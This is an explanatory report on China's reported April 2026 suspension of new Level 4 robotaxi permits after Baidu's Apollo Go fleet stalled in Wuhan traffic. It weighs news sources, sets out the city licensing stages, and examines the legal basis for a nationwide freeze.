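# China's April 2026 freeze on new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage

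## What happened in Wuhan, and how does China license robotaxis?

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi that passengers book through an app, with or without a safety driver on board. By early 2026, several companies ran them commercially in large Chinese cities. On the night of 31 March 2026, many robotaxis belonging to Baidu, the internet company best known for its search engine, stopped in traffic in the central Chinese city of Wuhan. On 14 April, three national ministries told local authorities to inspect their robotaxi programmes. On 29 April, Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had suspended new permits for Level 4 (L4) cars, which need no human to take over within the area and conditions they are designed for.

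A permit here means any official approval to test robotaxis on public roads, carry passengers in them or charge fares. The freeze is the suspension of new permits. It was separate from the halt to Baidu's existing service in Wuhan, which began on 1 April. The effect of a freeze depends on how Chinese cities issue permits, which this section explains after describing the night of the outage.

### The night of 31 March

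Wuhan police received the first calls about cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, blocking roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Officers went out with transport officials and Apollo Go staff. In a notice early the next morning, the police blamed a suspected system failure and said no one had been hurt.

Accounts differ slightly on when the outage began. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) gives 8:57 as the time the cars began to stop, while Caixin gives it as the time of the first call to police. Caixin's version is likelier, since the police would know when the call came in, and the first cars may well have stopped some minutes earlier. A July column, 新浪网's *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (2026), has the cars stopping at 8 p.m., which is hard to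 reconcile with the police time.

According to the same column, cars stopped on the Third Ring Road and on two bridges, Taizihu and Baishazhou. Another commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), adds the Second Ring Road. TechNode described cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. The doors still opened, but a traffic police officer said some passengers did not dare to get out into heavy traffic and called the police instead, as Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

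*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes the experience of one of these passengers, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. Lu called customer service several times and got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Apollo Go offered him a free ride, a further free trip and two vouchers of 20 yuan each.

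Other passengers got out sooner. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a passenger whose car turned one corner and stopped. A message on the screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered in well under a minute and said the network was down, and the passenger got out and walked away. TechNode, however, reported SOS buttons that failed and hotlines that were busy, so help evidently varied from car to car. The longest wait in these accounts was nearly two hours. By the early hours of 1 April, police and staff had got the passengers out of the last cars and were towing the cars away.

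Other drivers ran into some of the stationary cars. TechNode reported multiple rear-end collisions, and Wang noted that videos of them were circulating online. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the driver of a Tank 300, a Chinese off-road vehicle, came upon a robotaxi that had suddenly stopped, and that the authorities later divided the liability between the two sides. The statement that nobody was hurt comes from the police notice of that first morning. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, also credits it to the police on its *Entity* page for Baidu.

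### How many cars stopped?

The police notice referred only to "multiple" cars, and Baidu had not described the scale of the outage by 2 April, when Caixin published its report. All the figures in circulation therefore come from other sources.

The best figure for the number of cars is "at least 100". Reuters took it from the traffic police officer already mentioned, who gave it in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, and the AI Incident Database uses the same figure. Bloomberg wrote only "a number of" cars in its first story, *Baidu robotaxis freeze in Wuhan, sparking flurry of police calls*, and "over 100" in its report on the permit freeze four weeks later. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, also gives over a hundred, while Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) gives "around 100".

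The two July commentaries give lower figures, nearly 100 in 新浪网's and 80 to 100 in 凤凰网's, but neither names a source for its count and both appeared more than three months after the event. TechNode's "dozens" comes from witnesses and passengers, who could see only their own stretch of road. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* reports "hundreds", which no other account supports. An officer's statement made within a day of the event is stronger evidence than all of these, so "100 or more" is a fair reading, with no good basis for an upper limit.

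### Apollo Go and its rivals

Baidu launched Apollo Go in August 2021 under the Chinese name Luobo Kuaipao (萝卜快跑), and a year later began carrying passengers in Wuhan without a driver. Wuhan became its largest driverless operation in China. FintecDaily puts the service area there at 3,000 square kilometres and the peak load at 20 rides per car per day. Caixin reported that the Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars as of late 2024. If the fleet was still about that size in March 2026, the officer's figure is roughly one car in ten. The rest may have been elsewhere, parked or still driving.

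Low fares helped Apollo Go grow. A ten-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 in an ordinary taxi, according to the columnist 王 (2026) in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. Apollo Go completed 3.2 million rides across all its cities in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the number a year earlier. It operated in 22 cities in October 2025, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. By October 2026 it operated in 30, including some outside China and several still at the testing stage.

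Baidu's main domestic rivals are Pony.ai and WeRide. Reuters lists the three as China's largest operators, all with paid services in major Chinese cities and a presence in the Middle East, and Bloomberg ranks Baidu first. Pony.ai discloses more figures than Baidu. Its newest model first made a monthly operating profit per car in Shenzhen in February 2026, when it averaged 23 orders and 338 yuan of net revenue per car per day, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. Baidu said in August 2025 that its Wuhan cars had broken even in a similar sense, with each car's fares covering the direct cost of running it. Baidu does not publish its fleet size, so outsiders cannot compare the two companies directly.

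Making a profit on each car amounts to little while fleets are small, and companies need permits to add cars. More cars in a district mean shorter waits and shorter empty drives to the next passenger, up to the point where the cars compete for the same rides. 虎嗅网 lists four official decisions that limit how much a company can earn in a city: whether cars may run without a driver inside, which roads they may use, whether the company may charge fares, and how many cars it may add.

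### What Level 4 means

Chinese rules sort self-driving cars into three grades. The definitions here come from 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), draft rules from the industry bureau of the city of Xiamen. With "conditional" automation, the car does all the driving within its design conditions, but a driver must step in when the system prompts them. With "high" automation, or L4, the car also does all the driving within those conditions and may still request help, but the people on board are free to ignore the request. "Full" automation covers every road a human could drive.

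That definition depends heavily on the design conditions, which include the type and state of the road, the weather, other traffic, and the network connection and digital maps that the car uses. If an L4 car is outside those conditions or develops a fault, it must bring itself to a halt without relying on a person to take the wheel. Engineers call this a minimal-risk stop.

### Four stages, and who approves them

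In 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport issued national rules for testing self-driving cars and for trial passenger rides. Cities then wrote their own detailed rules. Shanghai's rules, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (上海市人民政府, 2021), took effect in February 2022 and cover every stage from first test to regular commercial operation.

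| Stage | What the operator may do in Shanghai | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Run the cars on designated public roads, with only trained test staff and ballast on board | The city's economy and informatization department |
| Demonstration application | Carry people or goods on trial, free of charge | The same department and the city's transport department |
| Demonstration operation | Carry people or goods as a trial business, and charge for it | The transport department |
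| Commercial operation | Run an ordinary transport business | No confirmation of a declaration; the operator needs a road-transport qualification and cars with product approval and full registration |

In each of the first three stages, the operator writes a "safety self-declaration" (安全性自我声明), and the department brings in other offices, third-party bodies and experts to confirm it. The operator then takes the confirmed declaration to the police, who issue temporary number plates. The car may not go on the road without plates, so each stage also requires police approval.

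A car can move to the next stage after covering a set distance or time in the previous one with no traffic offences and no accident that was the car's fault. Shanghai's rules don't specify the distance. Xiamen's draft sets the requirement at 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres, on the same roads where the car will later carry people. For demonstration operation, Shanghai also requires a road-transport qualification (the operator's own or a partner's), inspected cars, and more or less fixed routes and hours. At the fourth stage, temporary plates are no longer enough. The car needs the same kind of product approval as ordinary models, and the police register it like any other vehicle.

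The lead office varies by city. In Xiamen the industry bureau coordinates, the transport bureau oversees demonstration operation, and the traffic police issue the plates. In Shenzhen the transport bureau leads from the start.

### An operator that wants 50 more cars

Suppose a company already charges fares in Shanghai at the third stage, demonstration operation. It wants to add 50 cars there, of the same model and with the same software as its current fleet, and to expand to Shenzhen.

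For the 50 cars, the rules of 上海市人民政府 call for these approvals:

1. The economy and informatization department confirms a road-testing declaration for the new cars. The company has to explain why it needs them. Because they match the existing fleet, the department can check a sample and shorten the tests.
2. The police issue temporary plates.
3. After the required distance, the economy and informatization department and the transport department confirm a declaration for demonstration application, along with a plan that sets out the risks and what the company will do about them.
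4. After a further stretch without offences or accidents, the transport department confirms a declaration and a plan for demonstration operation, including the fares.

The shortcut for identical cars appears only in the article on road testing. The articles on the two later stages require the cars themselves to have completed the previous stage, so on a plain reading all 50 must go through every stage, with plates that match the stage they have reached. Full commercial operation would add another obstacle, because the transport department may then cap the number of robotaxis in the city.

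Shenzhen makes a company start almost from the beginning. The steps described here come from *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, a draft that the city's transport bureau (深圳市交通运输局) put out for comment to replace its 2022 rules, so the details could differ in the final text.

1. The transport bureau, acting for a joint group of four city offices, confirms a road-testing declaration within 20 working days. Cars that have passed the standard tests elsewhere need not repeat them, though the city may add tests for local conditions. The company begins on the simplest of four classes of road and needs a fresh review for each harder class.
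2. The traffic police issue temporary plates, valid only for the roads and the period in the declaration.
3. After 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres per car on those roads, the bureau confirms a declaration for demonstration application. Passengers at this stage are adult volunteers who have signed up under their real names, and the company insures each seat for at least two million yuan.
4. To take the driver out of the driving seat, the company needs a separate confirmation for driverless testing. The cars must first have a cumulative 30,000 kilometres behind them and have passed a driverless test on a closed site. The first batch for carrying people is ten cars at most, and the company can ask for more after 1,000 clean kilometres.
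5. After 10,000 kilometres of driverless testing, the bureau can confirm a declaration for driverless demonstration.

The four confirmations could take up to 20 working days each, for a total of 80 working days, or about sixteen weeks, not counting the driving, the road reviews and the plates. The company still could not charge passengers, because the draft covers only testing and demonstration application. Charging fares requires a further permit, like the one Apollo Go got in June 2023 for driverless paid rides in Pingshan, one district of Shenzhen.

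Permits also expire, so even a company with no plans to grow has to keep returning to the same offices. Xiamen's draft limits a declaration to 18 months. Under Shenzhen's draft, an operator that wants to continue must submit an updated declaration in the last two months of the current one, and its plates cannot remain valid after the declaration they are based on expires.

In this example, city offices issue every confirmation and every set of plates. Shenzhen's joint group reports to MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport every June and December, but the draft gives the ministries no role in decisions about individual companies or cars.

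## Who ordered the freeze, and how is it known?

City offices issue the permits, so a nationwide stop can happen either because someone above the cities tells them all to stop or because the cities each decide to stop at about the same time. The public evidence is an official account of a meeting held by departments of three ministries on 14 April 2026, and a Bloomberg report of 29 April based on unnamed people. Of the two, only the Bloomberg report mentions a suspension of permits.

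### The meeting of 14 April

That same evening, Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car-news service, listed the conveners as Equipment Industry Department I of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Traffic Management Bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, and the Transport Services Department of the Ministry of Transport. Each has a counterpart in the cities' permit process. This was a working meeting of departments rather than ministers, but its instructions went to the level of government that grants permits.

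According to the agency's summary, the meeting required local authorities to carry out a full self-inspection in light of "recent safety incidents", identify the main problems and correct them. They also had to improve their working arrangements and policies, supervise safety throughout testing and trial service, and get better at responding to emergencies. The departments promised to keep improving the rules and to set up a three-level system for evaluating safety.

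A shorter official version, the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), comes from the central government's English website. It describes a nationwide campaign of "self-inspection and rectification" (rectification is the usual official word for correcting faults found in an inspection). "Intelligent connected vehicles" is the official term for a class of cars that includes robotaxis.

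Neither summary mentions permits, Baidu or Wuhan. Journalists and analysts made the connection to the outage. *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, 2026), a Reuters story, attributed the instructions to a statement from the industry ministry, but the reporters themselves added that the meeting followed the Apollo Go outage. A day later, *Regulators tighten up autonomous driving pilots* (2026), a briefing from Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, gave the same background.

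The meeting came only two weeks after the Wuhan outage, so the two are almost certainly connected. The officials may also have had other incidents in mind. Hu, writing for the business site Bamboo Works, recalls a December 2025 accident in the city of Zhuzhou, where a self-driving car run by the company Hello reportedly put two people in hospital and local service stopped for a time.

The accounts use different words for the same instruction, which was to inspect and correct. In the Hunan version, officials "called for" orderly testing and "urged" local authorities to assess themselves. Wang and Woo wrote that China had "ordered" self-inspections. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs as Profitability Remains Out of Reach* (2026) uses the phrase "rectification order". A reader who sees "the order of 14 April" in a later article could easily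 mistake it for an order to stop issuing permits, but neither summary contains such an order.

Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, does not mention a permit suspension either. It classifies the meeting's measures as a testing requirement, with the status "under deliberation", and lists the self-assessments, the correction of risks and the planned evaluation system. The entry is useful evidence of what the ministries published, but a database of this kind would miss an instruction that officials gave by telephone or in an internal notice, so it is weak evidence of what they told the cities.

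### Bloomberg's sources

Bloomberg attributed its account to "people familiar with the matter", who stayed anonymous because they lacked permission to speak publicly. It did not say how many there were or whether they worked for a ministry, a city or a robotaxi company. Their employer matters because someone at a company that had just been refused a permit would know about the refusal but might only be guessing who ordered it.

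| | Official summary of 14 April | Bloomberg's unnamed sources, 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Departments of three ministries, giving instructions to local authorities | Three agencies, MIIT among them, and officials from cities with robotaxis or self-driving pilots |
| Reason | "Recent safety incidents" | The Wuhan outage, which had alarmed the authorities |
| Instruction to local governments | Self-inspection, correction of faults, closer supervision, better emergency response | A full self-review and closer safety monitoring |
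| New permits | No mention | Suspended, with no known end date |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan | No mention | Suspended during a local investigation |

The two columns agree wherever they overlap, but this is weak support for what Bloomberg's sources said about the permits. They needed no inside knowledge to describe the instruction to self-inspect, which had been public for two weeks when Bloomberg published, or the Wuhan shutdown, which anyone in the city who tried to book a car could have noticed. The only evidence for the permit claim is the sources' word and Bloomberg's judgement that they were in a position to know.

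Bloomberg's wording is also less specific than that of most articles that drew on it. Bloomberg reported that MIIT and two other agencies convened the meeting, but it wrote only that "China" had suspended permits, and later referred to "regulators". It did not report that the three agencies gave the order, that anyone gave it at the meeting, or when the suspension took effect.

Reuters tried to confirm the story the same day but wrote in its follow-up that it "could not immediately verify the report". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried the follow-up. Both agencies had faxed all three ministries and got no answer, and Baidu did not respond to either agency. The ministries could have had reasons to ignore the question, whether or not the story was right, so their silence is little evidence either way.

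Pony.ai and WeRide replied, but neither addressed new permits. Pony.ai told Reuters that its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were running normally and that preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were on schedule. WeRide said its services were also running as usual and that it supported the authorities' efforts on safety. A company can run its existing cars on the permits it already holds, and it can prepare for a new city before it has permission to operate there. Both companies' shares fell that day, which gave them a motive to deny the story if they knew it was false, but they did not deny it in these statements.

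### From "people familiar" to plain fact

Within hours, the attribution to Bloomberg's unnamed sources began to disappear from coverage. On 29 April, Semafor opened its item by stating as fact that China had suspended new robotaxi licences. *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026) did the same in its first sentence, mentioned the unnamed sources in its third, and credited Bloomberg at the bottom of the page. *China freezes new robotaxi licenses after Baidu chaos*, a brief on the risk-analysis site OODA Loop, still cited Bloomberg and its unnamed sources in the opening sentence. A day later, *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis* (McDee, 2026) reported the freeze on the car site ArenaEV without mentioning anonymous sources.

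On 4 May, Fortune (2026) published Gioino's article under a headline that presented the halt as fact. It reported without attribution that Beijing had suspended all new permits nationwide, and credited Bloomberg only in the next sentence, for the list of what the suspension blocked. Fortune's Chinese edition published a more cautious translation three days later. The translation puts "according to Bloomberg" before the suspension itself, and its headline includes a word meaning roughly "reportedly".

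Later reports were also more specific about who ordered the freeze. Bloomberg's "China" became "Beijing" in Fortune. *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, from the automotive research service AutoTechInsight, reports that regulators paused approvals nationwide. AI Law Wiki's *News-China-Freezes-Robotaxi-Licenses-2026* (2026) says that "national regulators" froze the permits on approximately 29 April. Bloomberg published its report on that date, but did not give it as the date of the freeze. By 29 May, Ro (2026), in *Chinese authorities impose a cooling-off period for robotaxis*, attributed the decision to MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport, without offering evidence. Most likely, Ro or an earlier source assumed that the unnamed regulators who stopped the permits were the three ministries known to have met on 14 April.

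Hu was more careful, calling it a "reported pause" and treating the 14 April meeting as a separate event. But Hu cited "several foreign media reports" for the pause, which makes the evidence sound broader than it was.

Of the thirteen outlets compared here besides Bloomberg, only Caixin, the Chinese business magazine, seems to have had its own sources on the restrictions. EVMagz, a trade site, drew on Caixin. Reuters, Fortune, OODA Loop, Alvarez's site EVwire and the investment site Invezz credit Bloomberg, while Bamboo Works credits foreign media in general. Semafor, ArenaEV, AutoTechInsight, AI Law Wiki and the car site Carscoops present the freeze as a fact.

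### Caixin's version

Caixin's article of 4 May reported that tighter regulation threatened to slow the growth of robotaxi fleets. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026), published on 28 May, reported that regulators had imposed "a brief operational pause". EVMagz (2026), relaying more of the Chinese reporting, said regulators had been more lenient than some in the industry expected, but many newly added cars still could not take passengers. Observers expected the review to run until at least the end of June.

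Caixin's account differs slightly from Bloomberg's, in which companies could not add any cars to their fleets. If Caixin's reporters had simply repeated Bloomberg, they would probably have described the restriction the same way. Instead, industry sources inside China described a restriction on new cars in somewhat different terms a month later, which makes it much more likely that both accounts reflect a real restriction.

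Caixin adds very little about who was responsible. Its article attributes the pause to "regulators". According to the AI-generated digest beside the article, the three ministries ordered the industry in mid-April to correct its faults, which matches the official summary.

### Two chief executives disagree

The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation came from WeRide's earnings call on 13 May. According to the transcript from WeRide (2026), a Bank of America analyst asked how the reported halt to new approvals would affect the company. Its chief executive, Tony Han, replied that everybody had already heard of "the recent halt on new self-driving approvals". He called it "more of a short-term regulatory adjustment" than a structural change. He said WeRide had been talking to both central and local government and had received assurances that their support for self-driving remained very strong.

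Han may have learned of the halt from the press, since he also said "we have seen the reports". But he ran one of the companies it would have affected and was in contact with the officials concerned, and he accepted the question's premise even though the investors he was speaking to would have welcomed a denial. In remarks that EVMagz relayed later, he asked for regulation based on each company's safety record, with tighter limits on the weaker companies. That request would be odd if no restriction applied to the whole industry.

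Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, gave a different account two weeks later, in an interview with Reuters on 26 May. According to *China's self-driving safety review leaves Pony.ai unaffected* (Rakhrai, 2026), which relays the interview, Peng said that the review was mainly about how companies and local authorities keep self-driving cars safe, that Pony.ai had completed all the required evaluations, and that the review did not involve suspending licences.

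Taken literally, Peng's statement contradicts Bloomberg's report. But Peng may have meant only that no company had lost a permit it already held, or that the self-inspection was separate from the pause on new permits. The second reading would fit the official summary, which contains no mention of permits.

Peng also had a reason to play down any suspension, because he was giving investors good news the same day. In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), he said the company expected to pass 3,500 robotaxis by year-end, up from an earlier target of 3,000. The prepared remarks by Peng and his chief technology officer do not mention a suspension. Asked about regulation on the call, Peng answered that current policy discussions had no direct impact on the business, as Barchart reported, and that higher safety standards could favour companies already operating at scale.

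Pony.ai's own finance chief, Wang Haojun, made the company sound less insulated from the freeze. EVMagz reported that Wang called stricter oversight and higher entry requirements a natural part of moving from pilot projects to large-scale business. On whether permits had stopped, Han's answer deserves more weight than Peng's, because Han was admitting something awkward for his company while Peng was reassuring the market. Neither Han nor Peng named the body that had made the decision.

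### A meeting with eight companies

There may have been an earlier meeting. Carscoops (2026), citing the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia, reports that after the outage the three ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet and data regulator, met with eight of the country's biggest self-driving companies. The officials demanded a "comprehensive self-inspection". McDee also reports a meeting with eight companies, dates it to early April, and names only the transport and industry ministries.

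The Carscoops and McDee accounts probably go back to the same Nikkei article, so they are best counted as one source. Both mention eight companies, and both refer to the end of May, Carscoops for a national decision on preventing further incidents and McDee for the possible return of permits.

Nikkei's source seems more likely to be describing a separate meeting than the 14 April one with some details changed, although the demand for self-inspection is nearly the same. In the official summary, the departments addressed local authorities, and Bloomberg's sources also said city officials attended. In Nikkei's account, companies and a fourth agency were present. It would be natural for regulators to question the companies first and instruct the cities afterwards.

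If the earlier meeting did take place, it is less clear who stopped the permits. The ministries could have told companies directly to hold back their applications and new cars, without any city formally refusing a permit. The Cyberspace Administration could also have been involved in the decision. These are only possibilities, because neither Carscoops nor McDee reports that officials announced a suspension at this meeting.

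### Did the three ministries give the order?

There is a fair circumstantial case that the three ministries ordered the freeze. They issued the 2021 national rules on which cities base their own, and Shenzhen's draft rules cite those national rules in the first article. Shenzhen's permit group consists of the city's transport bureau, industry bureau, traffic police, and development and reform commission. Three of these four offices work in the field of a ministry that took part in the 14 April meeting, and would be unlikely to ignore an instruction from it. Bloomberg's sources also described a single nationwide suspension, which is what an order from the central government would produce. Bloomberg also reported that regulators had frozen approvals once before, in late 2024.

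The permits could also have stopped without such an order. A city official who had just heard from three ministries that local robotaxi programmes needed a full inspection would have had little reason to approve 50 more cars before it was over, and could be blamed if those cars then blocked a ring road. If officials in enough cities reasoned this way, the result would look much like a national freeze to a company waiting for permits. In that case, the ministries would have caused the freeze without ordering it, and Peng's remark that the review involved no suspension would be accurate.

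Caution among local officials explains the breadth of the freeze less well. Cities compete for robotaxi companies, and some would probably have tried to carry on if the choice had been theirs. The way the freeze ended doesn't settle who ordered it. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports, again citing people familiar with the matter, that permits returned in "some cities" after the April suspension. This could have happened because cities finished their own inspections at different speeds or because ministries cleared them one at a time.

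It is unclear whether the permits stopped before or after the ministries met. Bloomberg's sources gave no starting date for the freeze, so the cities could have stopped issuing permits in the first days of April, before the meeting.

One or more of the three ministries most likely ordered the freeze. The main evidence is that Bloomberg's sources described it as national. This is still an inference, since none of the accounts cites a written order, a city notice that refers to one, or a named official who confirms or denies the freeze.

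## What legal form did the freeze take?

A written order could exist even though none of the accounts cites one, because a ministry can send a notice to local offices without publishing it. But Chinese officials have mostly run the robotaxi programme through published, numbered documents, so a nationwide halt without one would be unusual.

The 2021 national rules on testing are numbered 工信部联通装〔2021〕97号. The first characters show that MIIT issued them jointly with other bodies, and 97 is the serial number. Local offices cite that number when they write their own rules. The industry, police and transport offices of Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, did so in *苏州市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）* (2022). That document has its own number and also cites a second numbered notice on how to carry out the national rules.

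On 6 May 2026, during the freeze and a week after Bloomberg's report, three Chongqing city offices issued *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）*, which covers motorway tests of cars at Level 3 ("conditional" automation) and above. The document is marked for public release and lists the 2021 national rules among its legal bases. So the national rules were still in force, and a large city was still preparing for future tests, though it may not have granted any permits that month.

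Digital Policy Alert lists the 14 April meeting under the event type "order", but that is the database's own label for the plan for closer supervision.

### The 2021 national rules

The three ministries published the rules on 27 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The new rules replaced rules from 2018 that covered only road testing, and added demonstration application.

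The ministries had released a draft for comment that January, *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）（征求意见稿）*. It sets out in detail who may approve, suspend and revoke, but it is not the law in force, and the final wording may differ. Under the draft, a company applied for a notice of approval, but in practice, cities working under the final rules confirm the company's own safety self-declaration.

Under Article 3 of the draft, the three ministries set up a joint mechanism to promote testing and publish information about it. Article 4 lets provincial and city authorities write detailed rules and run the programmes. These authorities receive and review applications and issue the permits. Local rules based on the final version, such as Shenzhen's draft, keep this division of work.

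By 2021, more than 26 provinces and cities had written their own rules under the 2018 version of the national rules, according to the ministries' drafting note. A national halt therefore had to work through many local offices, each with its own procedure.

Article 32 of the draft requires the local authorities to revoke a permit and end the activity if:

- the car is not the one described in the application;
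- the authorities consider that the activity carries a "major safety risk" (重大安全风险);
- the car runs a red light, drives the wrong way or commits another offence serious enough to cost a driver their licence or put them in detention;
- an accident has grave results, such as death, serious injury or the destruction of a vehicle.

Of the grounds in Article 32, "major safety risk" best fits the Wuhan outage. A city could reasonably have found such a risk after 100 cars stopped in traffic. But Article 32 deals with permits that companies already hold. It would have supported action against Apollo Go in Wuhan, and possibly against its cars in other cities, but it does not cover refusing new applications from Pony.ai or WeRide.

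Article 35 is narrower and allows a company that fails to report a serious accident within 24 hours to be barred from testing or carrying passengers for 24 months. City rules are similar. Articles 28 and 29 of Shanghai's draft revision of its detailed rules, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, set out when officials may suspend or end a single operator's activities.

The 2021 draft has no clause that lets the three ministries halt new permits nationwide. The final text could contain one, but that would be odd in a system where cities decide on permits and the ministries coordinate them.

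The cities hardly needed a suspension clause. Under Articles 11 and 19, a company that wants more cars must justify the request, and an official can find the justification inadequate. Local authorities also choose which roads to open, and the draft gives them no deadline for answering.

This discretion goes back to the start of the programme. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, noted that the 2018 rules contained no objective criteria for reviewing applications, and expected the authorities to have considerable freedom in practice. Later rules added many criteria, such as minimum test distances, but these do more to limit what an office may approve than to require it to approve anything.

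### The 2023 pilot guide

A separate programme gives the ministries a more direct power to suspend. On 17 November 2023, the three ministries and the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development launched a pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that were ready for mass production. The implementation guide *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）* (2023) sets out the pilot's rules.

Lawyers at the firm Han Kun explained the procedure a few weeks later in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段志超 et al., 2023). A carmaker and an operator apply together, with the consent of the city where the cars will run. The province's industry department forwards the application, and the four ministries choose the participants. The carmaker then tests the model under official supervision and applies to MIIT for product approval. Only approved models can go on the road, and only in a limited area.

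Part 4 of the pilot guide, on "suspension and exit", allows suspension if the carmaker fails in its duty to build cars that match the approved model and keep them safe, if the carmaker or the operator neglects network or data security, or if the four ministries or the provincial authorities see some other "safety risk" (安全风险) in how the pilot is being run. To resume after a suspension on either of the last two grounds, a participant must correct the fault, pass an assessment by provincial offices and get confirmation from MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments.

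Participants must leave the pilot altogether if the driving system has a hazard that cannot be fixed, or if it causes an accident that kills one person or seriously injures three and the car's side is mostly to blame. They must also leave if they hide information or submit false documents, or if the authorities find another serious problem.

Another clause, in Part 3, applies to the driving software. City police may report a car whose driving system has caused three offences worth at least three penalty points each, or two accidents for which it bore at least half the blame. They may also report a car that has caused a public stir or that they consider seriously unsafe. If the city then finds a hazard, it tells the carmaker and the operator to stop using that version of the system in all their pilot cars. Article 32 of the 2021 draft has no equivalent because it deals with permits and the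 cars listed on them.

The ministries probably could not have used the guide to stop new robotaxi permits. The guide requires a safety officer in the driver's seat, which rules out driverless services like Apollo Go's in Wuhan, and it refers applicants for road tests to the 2021 rules. 段志超 and colleagues thought a robotaxi company could in theory join the pilot as an operator, but noted that officials had not settled how the pilot would connect with the cities' existing demonstration and commercial programmes.

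The guide therefore governs robotaxis only if they take part in the pilot, with an approved model and someone behind the wheel. A broad reading of the "safety risk" ground would let the ministries suspend every participant at once. Even then, the cities could have kept issuing permits under the 2021 rules. A halt to new product approvals would also be publicly visible, because MIIT has to announce each model it approves, where it may run and how long the approval lasts.

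### Three readings

If no published clause provides for a nationwide halt, it must have taken some less visible form. There are three realistic possibilities.

| Form | Evidence that would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| A formal order that the ministries did not publish | A title or document number in a city notice, a company filing or a letter of refusal | No account cites one |
| An oral or internal instruction to local authorities | Officials or companies who describe it; approvals that stop in many cities at about the same time | Bloomberg's unnamed sources describe a national suspension and a meeting attended by city officials, but no wording |
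| Local offices holding back approvals on their own during the inspection | Different stopping dates; some cities that carry on | In July, permits returned in some cities, but the dates on which each city stopped are unknown |

The best argument that the freeze was a formal order is that the ministries have put much smaller matters in writing than a nationwide stop to new L4 permits. The drafting note records that in June 2019 they jointly issued a notice that only told local authorities to report on how testing was going. A written order would also protect local officials who had to turn down a company their city had spent years trying to attract.

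But the ministries would have had to send that order to dozens of local governments, whose officials would then have had to explain it to applicants, so someone would probably have quoted it by now. In 2018, the General Office of China's State Council also told agencies to publish any general document that affects the rights of companies or citizens, and not to issue such documents internally. An official who wanted a quick, temporary halt therefore had good reason not to issue a written internal order.

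An oral or internal instruction fits better. Ministry officials could have told the cities on 14 April, or by telephone afterwards, to approve nothing new until they had finished their inspections. The official English summary does not mention such an instruction, but it is short and may not include everything officials said at the meeting. An instruction of this kind would also explain why Bloomberg's sources knew of no end date, since it may have set none or tied the halt to an inspection with no fixed length.

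The instruction may have been ambiguous. If a ministry official told the cities to be "prudent" about new approvals, a city might well have treated that as a ban, and James Peng of Pony.ai could still say in May that the review involved no suspension. There is no direct evidence of what the instruction said, or that one was given.

The reported breadth of the freeze makes it less likely that the local offices acted on their own, though they would have needed only their ordinary discretion to do so.

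The return of permits in July does little to show which of the three readings is correct. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, received a test permit in Shenzhen after the freeze. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) describes authorisation as back in force nationwide. Both descriptions could be right. Shenzhen would have issued the permit whether it had been waiting for the ministries or for its own inspectors.

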